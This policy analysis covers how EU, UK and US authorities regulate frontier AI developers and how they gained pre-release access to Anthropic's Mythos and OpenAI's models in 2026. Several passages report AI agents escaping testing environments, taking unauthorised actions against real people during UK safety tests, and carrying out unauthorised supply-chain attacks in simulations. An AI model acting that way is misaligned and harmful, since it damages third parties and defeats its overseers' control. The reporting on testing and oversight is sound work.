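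Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act, according to a report reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Dawes said that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money".

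Those figures describe the companies least willing to cooperate, because Ofcom fines companies that have already failed to comply. Byrne says that Ofcom contacted about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. The others may not all have complied fully, but open defiance was rare. The four fined sites that blocked British users gave Ofcom part of what it wanted, but they paid it nothing.

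Larger companies, which have British advertisers and users to keep, have fought Ofcom in court instead of ignoring it. In late October 2026 Meta, X and TikTok lost a challenge to its demands for data on content moderation, after failing to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Byrne says 4chan has already accepted that it may be blocked in Britain, so Ofcom has little to threaten it with.

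OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like Meta than like 4chan, because they have London offices and British business customers. The developer most like 4chan would be a foreign company that publishes model weights for anyone to download and earns nothing in the UK. Ofcom's experience suggests that a British frontier AI law would have little effect on such a company, and blocking its website would not remove copies that British users already had.

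Congress could also make foreign regulators more cautious. Two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue what Byrne calls foreign censors. Supporters of the bills are concerned with speech, so it is unclear how far the bills would protect an AI developer that objected to handing over safety tests.

### X and Grok

In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after manipulated sexual images, and possibly images of child abuse, appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reported that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened its own investigation of X that month under the Online Safety Act.

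Both regulators could act quickly, without a new theory of jurisdiction, because X already had duties as a platform with users in their territory. Their investigations concern what X allowed to appear and how it handled the risk. Neither law requires xAI to show officials how it trained Grok or what it tested before release.

An investigation is also weak evidence that a company answers to a regulator, since officials can open one without the company's agreement. The pictures did affect the law. British ministers cited concerns about Grok when they proposed extending the Online Safety Act to chatbots. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse.

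### How far these cases are a guide to the AI Act

The older cases are most reliable as a guide to whether the EU can regulate a company with no office there. Judges in London and Rome accepted that data protection law can apply to a foreign company because of whose data it uses. The EU's claim to jurisdiction under the AI Act is easier to defend than the ICO's claim over Clearview, because the Act explicitly covers providers based outside the EU.

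Copyright is a poorer comparison because Getty had to show that copying took place in the UK, while the AI Act's duties depend on a model reaching the EU market. The Commission would not have the same problem, but Getty's difficulty supports the territorial objection to the Act's copyright duty.

The 4chan case is a warning that fines can be hard to collect, but most frontier developers could not copy 4chan's strategy without giving up the European market. The Commission would need an American court only if the company had too little money or property in the EU to cover a fine. The reluctance Contreras described in American courts, especially towards foreign penalties, could then also protect an AI developer.

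Cases under the AI Act are likely to be slow too. OpenAI won its case 16 months after the fine, and Clearview's has lasted far longer without a ruling on the merits. A developer that wants to resist the first AI Act fine will have good reason to appeal, and the dispute could outlast several generations of its models. Procedure may matter as much as substance, since the Garante spent more than a year and a half on its case and lost without a hearing on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

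None of the older cases shows whether a regulator can act on something that happens inside a developer's tests. Clearview, ChatGPT, Gemini and 4chan were already in use, and Getty's claim about training failed for lack of evidence before the judge could consider it. The Commission will therefore have to rely on the wording of the AI Act for the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from testing environments.

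## What developers have signed, published and held back

A developer that sells models in the EU must comply with the AI Act but can refuse to sign the Code of Practice. Each frontier developer has therefore had to choose whether to accept the Code's detailed rules, and several have published their reasons. These choices are better evidence than general statements about responsible AI, because signing creates work for a company and gives the AI Office specific promises to check.

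### Who signed the EU Code

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Some companies had dropped off the list, including Accexible, a small firm, possibly because some of them did not make general-purpose models. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, had joined. No frontier developer had changed its position.

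OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. Anthropic said the Code advanced values it had long championed. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the same article quotes it calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

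Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 18 July 2025 (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still had not signed a year later, just before enforcement began (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Code has no deadline for signing, so Meta could still join.

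METR (2026), a research group that tests frontier models, points out that Meta must still show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta did join a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026, while urging the EU not to make regulation more complex, according to Bug.hr's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*.

Meta released its newest flagship model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. Its duties under the Act probably do not depend on whether Meta publishes the weights, although Constantin (2026) argued that they would in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. The Act's open-source exception does not cover models with systemic risk, and Muse Wonder is very likely to be one if it matches ChatGPT and Claude, as Meta claims.

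Besides lighter scrutiny, companies that signed could expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If that pressure worked, the signatures are evidence of the EU's influence, but Meta refused to sign, so a large American company could withstand it.

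DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu), three leading Chinese developers, had taken no public position on the Code by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Act covers them if they offer their weights for download in the EU, but those that earn little there have less to lose than OpenAI or Google by ignoring the AI Office. Chinese law already requires these companies to tell the Chinese authorities when their models generate illegal content.

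### What a signature adds

A company that signed the Code may have agreed to what it would have done anyway. Developers helped to shape the Code, which went through four drafts in about ten months. The drafters held more than ten workshops with model providers, and all the Western frontier developers took part, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

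*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. It did not claim that the companies complied. A company's statement that it tests for biological risks, for example, does not show that its tests would satisfy the AI Office. The study does suggest that much of the Code turned existing industry practice into commitments to a regulator.

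Such commitments can still matter, because a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time. Writing about a Californian law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic argued that legislation stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows.

### The pledges made at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

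Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

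Several companies that have not signed the EU Code did sign the Seoul pledge, including Meta and three Chinese developers. The pledge was easier to sign because it had no supervisor or penalties. The companies that wrote a framework might have done so without the pledge, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how little Britain could do about a suspected breach. Google opened the model to users in March 2025 and published a model card, a document describing its abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including checks by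 AISI.

Google had described the March release as experimental, so the disagreement was partly about whether a company should publish its safety results when it first lets people use a model or only when it considers the model finished. Signatories of the Seoul pledge promised transparency but set no date for it. Under the EU Code, a signatory's report is due by the day the company places the model on the market, whatever it calls the release. But that report goes to the AI Office, so British parliamentarians might still not have seen it.

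Since the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies continue to sign pledges. In September 2026, executives went to the White House and signed an accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

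### How researchers have scored the companies

Several studies have scored companies on how well they kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 66%.

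The scores partly reflect how much a company publishes. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, but some may protect them well and choose not to explain how. Companies that signed in the first round generally scored higher than those that signed later. The researchers thought this was probably because the pledges suited the first group's existing business practices, and the same difficulty applies to the EU Code.

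*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria for how a company finds, analyses, reduces and manages risk. The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so the standard is demanding. The frameworks scored poorly, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

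The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3 in July 2026. A panel of seven experts considered 37 indicators, from safety tests to whistleblowing rules, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | EU Code | Seoul pledge | Published a safety framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.66 |
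| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No public position | Signed | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | Not signed | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Not signed | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | 0.33 |

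Companies that signed the whole Code ranked first, second, third and last. Meta, which refused to sign, ranked fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition and well ahead of xAI and Mistral. A signature is therefore a poor guide to how seriously a company takes safety, at least as this panel judged it. Nine companies are too few for firm conclusions, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

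Mistral could be complying with the Code despite its score. The Code requires a framework only for models with systemic risk and does not always require companies to publish it, so Mistral could have given the AI Office a framework that the panel never saw. None of the studies had access to the confidential documents that companies send to the AI Office, so none measured compliance with the AI Act.

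### One document for several laws

Companies also have to comply with US state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. METR's comparison shows where these laws differ from the EU's rules.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, with exceptions | Above 10^26 operations; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
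| Includes manipulation of people | Yes | No | No |
| Who receives the safety framework | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public | The public |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances |

EU rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than the American state laws, but the state laws require companies to publish more. California also holds companies to the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine is far higher for a large developer, at €1.2 billion for a company with annual sales of €40 billion.

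In May 2026, OpenAI published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and the EU. It is both the full framework that California requires and the public summary of a longer framework under the EU Code. Its main term, "systemic risk", comes from the EU, and OpenAI also uses it for California's "catastrophic risk". The document covers the four risks in the EU Code, including manipulation, and OpenAI follows the Code's rules on when to update a model report.

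California's influence is clearest in the definitions. OpenAI treats a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which closely follows California's SB 53. Its description of loss of control, also taken from that law, includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI has mostly combined the two sets of requirements, taking the structure from the EU and the thresholds for harm from California.

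OpenAI, however, sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after launch. Signatories to the Code are expected to set measurable tiers for all four risks. The version that the AI Office receives may go further, but the public one is weakest on manipulation, the only one of the four that California leaves out.

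According to the document, OpenAI's American operating company is also responsible for compliance in California, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's models with systemic risk in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee those risks for EU purposes. This gives the Commission a company inside the EU to enforce the rules against, though it could ask whether the Irish subsidiary developed the models or had them developed, as the Act's definition of a provider requires.

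Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, presenting it as a response to SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". The announcement did not mention manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic listed it among the risks the framework covered. The EU Code is the most likely reason, since the American state laws do not require companies to cover manipulation. If so, this is a small but fairly specific case of EU rules leading an American company to expand its framework.

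OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal frameworks separate from their voluntary ones, the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they can change as they like. The legal documents sometimes add new commitments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities, but its governance framework commits it to sending authorities legally required reports on time. That reporting duty is better evidence of a law's effect than a list of tests OpenAI was already running.

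Meta's documents seem closer to California's law, SB 53, than to the EU's. In its framework, the company promises to assess the risk of catastrophe from models it uses internally and to give the authorities summaries as appropriate. SB 53 requires large developers to send such summaries to a state agency, normally every three months.

The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that legislation had an effect, but the deadlines were only months apart, so it is unclear which legislature had more influence. METR (2025) wrote a model framework that makes it easier to satisfy both sets of rules by combining the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53 and marking the source of each passage.

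### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe without a treaty. Bradford lists five conditions for this to happen. The EU must have a large market, the ability to write and enforce rules, and stricter rules than other countries. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper or more practical for a company to make one product to the EU standard than to make several versions.

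Bradford calls the Brussels effect "de facto" when companies follow EU rules everywhere for their own convenience, and "de jure" when other governments copy the rules. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied both ideas to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expected parts of the EU's planned AI law to spread in both ways, and thought the de facto effect was particularly likely among large American technology companies with systems the law would class as high-risk, such as recruitment software.

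That prediction cannot be tested yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Siegmann and Anderljung also wrote before lawmakers settled the duties for general-purpose models, but their reasoning about cost applies well to frontier developers. Suppose a company spends €500 million on training a model and has EU sales of €2 billion a year. Doing the testing and security work that the Code expects once, on a model it sells everywhere, would add €30 million. Training a second model for Europe would cost another €500 million, and leaving Europe would cost the company its €2 billion a year in sales there.

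The same reasoning predicts that duties which are easy to confine to Europe will stay there. A company can send a report only to the AI Office, or add a label only to its European app. OpenAI's framework fits this prediction. Its assessments cover models under both laws, but OpenAI commits to updating a model report after a serious incident only for models subject to the AI Act. A customer in Manchester therefore benefits from any extra tests OpenAI runs for the EU.

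The copyright duty is the hardest to confine to Europe, since a developer that leaves a European newspaper out of its training data leaves it out of the model for every customer. This helps explain why xAI accepted the safety chapter and refused the copyright one. A safety report adds to a company's costs, but a limit on training data could make the model worse in every market. In theory, the Brussels effect is strongest where a company has to sell the same product everywhere, but here that has also given companies more reason to resist.

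Evidence that EU rules shape foreign laws, the de jure effect, is mixed. The American state laws came after the AI Act and, like the Code, require frameworks, model reports and incident reports. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. The Code also drew on that practice, so the similarities may come from the companies as much as from the EU. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois's annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, have no direct equivalent in the Code, so the EU could end up borrowing from the states.

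### Products kept out of the EU

Companies have sometimes held products back from Europe instead of adapting them. The best-known cases mostly involve laws other than the AI Act, although opponents of EU regulation often blame the Act for such decisions.

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in the US and UK in March 2023 and in the EU that July | Data protection: the Irish regulator wanted more information first |
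| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and began a limited one in March 2025 | Data protection: training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta withheld them from the EU in July 2024, and later licences excluded EU companies | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; reports pointed to data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple announced a delay in June 2024 and launched in the EU in spring 2025 | Competition: the Digital Markets Act's rules on working with rivals' products |
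| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in the US in December 2024 and in the EU and UK about two months later | OpenAI did not name a single law |

All of these decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for model providers began. Companies may have been preparing for the Act, but regulators could already enforce data protection and competition law. Llama is the closest case to a frontier developer keeping a model out of the EU, and even there Meta's complaint was mainly about its right to train on Europeans' data.

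Britain kept the EU's data protection law almost word for word, yet Meta launched its assistant there in October 2024, five months before launching it in the EU. The EU delay therefore seems to have depended more on how regulators applied the law than on its text. Sora was delayed in both markets, although Britain has no AI Act.

Keeping a product out of the EU also weakens the Brussels effect, because the company then has no reason to change the version that everyone else uses. So far, companies have mostly delayed releases by a few months or left out features, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their main models in the EU.

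Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The closest European precedent is Italy's temporary data protection ban on OpenAI in 2023.

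## Who got to test Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

Governments want to test frontier models before release, preferably without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. In 2026, they differed in their power to get this access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The UK had to ask for access, and the EU could not enforce the AI Act until 2 August. The United States, Anthropic's home country, could use export controls to decide which foreigners used the models.

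There have been four versions of these models, though press reports often call them all "Mythos". Since June, Anthropic has released each new model in two configurations. Fable, the public one, has safeguards that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for approved users.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | AISI | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
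|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 | Tested it before release | Received an offer in late May but no working access |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Trusted partners, then approved US organisations from 30 June | Was testing it by 28 July | Was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Vetted users, reportedly only in the US | Did not test it before release | Had no access as of 10 September |
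| Mythos 5.2 | November | Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks | Tested it before release | No known announcement |

### How AISI's voluntary testing works

A developer that agrees to testing gives AISI access to a model, often before release and sometimes in a version that customers never see. AISI measures what dangerous tasks the model can do and tries to get around its safeguards. It tells the company what it finds, and the company can make changes before launch. AISI also shares findings with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

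Anthropic used to give government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that were not public, and internal security information, and it changed its defences in response to what they found. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) recounts this from the company's own description in September 2025.

AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's consent because anybody can download them. This year it compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. It can also use a closed model after release, as any customer can, but the safeguards then hide some of the abilities it wants to measure, and it is too late to influence the launch.

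By February 2024, the AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release. Its blog describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026, but announces no similar partnerships with Meta or xAI.

### April: AISI tests Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did.

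AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. In the hardest hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

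British ministers could use these results quickly. Two days later, the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the increased risk (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). The institute kept its access and had received a newer version of the model by May.

EU officials had much less information about Mythos. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, but Anthropic had not let it test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not answer when Politico asked whether that contact covered Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

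Lawyers could disagree about whether the AI Act applied. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. Farrell argued that the Act covers a model's risks from the start of training if the company plans to sell the model in the EU. In April the disagreement made little practical difference, because enforcement was almost four months away.

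Some American agencies also lacked access at first. Farrell notes that the White House was reportedly still seeking it for them in April. By early June, Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

### May: the offer to ENISA

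European politicians pressed Anthropic throughout May. Thirty MEPs from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, asking for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited the company to a hearing on 6 May, which it declined, citing short notice. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that talks had not produced access, but that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once it had its powers.

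After a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the EU to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA would be the first EU body to join Glasswing, Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The offer came before Mythos 5 existed as a product, so it presumably concerned Mythos Preview.

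ENISA could not start testing, because the two sides first had to agree how it would use the model securely. Pisonero Hernández wrote in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that a source close to the talks told Agence Europe an "appropriate framework" had to come first. Some of the delay that followed therefore came from European preparations, not from Anthropic's reluctance.

### June: the American order

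Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the weeks before the release, AISI and the US government both tried to break through Fable 5's safeguards, with Anthropic's agreement.

On 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls.

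The US government relied on its export-control powers and cited national security, though Anthropic's statement did not identify the specific regulation. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The order would therefore have stopped a French engineer in Boston from using Fable 5, though its wording would have allowed an American in Paris to continue. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

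Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers to be sure of complying with the US order, but left its other models running. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company obeyed the order, though it said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

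Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use the older model, Mythos Preview, after the US order, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Constantin also described ENISA as cut off, and CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) listed the agency among the organisations that had received Mythos. But an ENISA official had said after the offer that the agency did not have active access, so in June it probably lost only the prospect of access.

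Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. AISI was an exception, and on 28 July it was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that neither company sold, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. It also ran cyberattack simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released that month. It is unclear whether AISI needed American approval to test Mythos 5.

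### September: AISI misses Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1 on 1 September. METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own. AISI did not test the model before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had refused AISI access while granting it to similar American organisations. The decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

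The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic. The company said it was working to expand access to Mythos 5.1, according to Ticong, but neither Anthropic nor the Cabinet Office said whether AISI would get the model later.

The EU had a legal advantage over Britain on Mythos 5.1, even though ENISA did not have the model either. Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). If it sold Fable 5.1 in the EU, the company would also take on duties for the model underlying Mythos 5.1. Under the Code, it would have to give the AI Office its model report by launch day, while AISI had no right to see that report.

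On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The American restrictions had complicated months of negotiations over the type and scope of access. ENISA may use the model only for defence.

Accounts of the delay differ because they count from different events. ENISA got access 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 104 days after the San Francisco meeting and 93 days after the release of Mythos 5. Reports of a three-month delay and of a five-month delay are therefore both correct. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gives the three-month figure in its web address.

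### OpenAI's models

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer the EU access. In May, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's discussions, wrote to the Commission offering a model that could find security flaws. ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It was the first model the company had placed at the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

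The gap between one week for Astra and five months for Mythos exaggerates the difference between the companies. OpenAI was releasing Astra broadly, so sharing it with a European agency was a smaller step than sharing a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. OpenAI's offer of its specialised cyber model is a fairer comparison, and OpenAI was ahead there too.

Kelly reported that AISI tested Astra before release, in the same month that Anthropic left the institute out. On 28 September the institute published a critical finding that, in simulations, Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

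By then, OpenAI's cooperation was also in doubt. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports on 25 September said that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

### From November: Mythos 5.2

By November AISI was testing Anthropic's models again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it was one of three evaluators, with METR and Frontier Design, that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Security teams can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programme, as the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page explains. Large business customers can also use it indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws.

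Other governments gained access in the autumn. India's cyber response agency, CERT-In, had received a Mythos model by early November, though The Indian Express does not say which version. CERT-In chose to run only small experiments because it did not want to send sensitive government data to servers outside its control.

American public bodies got more convenient access. On 1 December, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved US public-sector security teams on a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The teams can use it there on data covered by US arms-export rules.

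The Commission does not appear to have announced whether ENISA has Mythos 5.2. Techzine reported that the Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform could remove one cause of the summer's delay, because the EU would not have to design new security arrangements for each model.

### Why access differed

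AISI's technical skill best explains why it got to test Mythos in April and the EU's AI Office did not. AISI had already tested at least 16 models, and the government had let it pay experts up to twice normal civil service salaries. The AI Office had struggled to hire, partly because of rigid pay scales, and The Decoder argues that Europe's main problem was that it had no counterpart able to work at the same technical level. Anthropic gained useful testing from AISI and could expect less from the AI Office, which had never handled such a model.

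A lack of skill cannot explain why Anthropic refused to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 in September, because AISI had the same staff when it tested Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. Events during AISI's July tests may have damaged trust. AI agents, mostly running on Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations. That could explain the refusal, but Ticong, who reported both events, could not say why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently. Anthropic did let METR test Mythos 5.1, though for a different risk.

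The EU's lack of enforcement powers before August may explain why ENISA's access came late, and the dates fit fairly well. ENISA got Mythos 5 thirty-nine days after the Commission's powers began, including the power to compel access to a model. However, Anthropic made its offer in May, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure worked. Anthropic may have wanted to settle the matter before August, but it may equally have been responding to the MEPs or to OpenAI's offer. The Commission's powers did not get ENISA Mythos 5.1, but this is weak evidence against their effectiveness because the Commission is not known to have formally demanded it.

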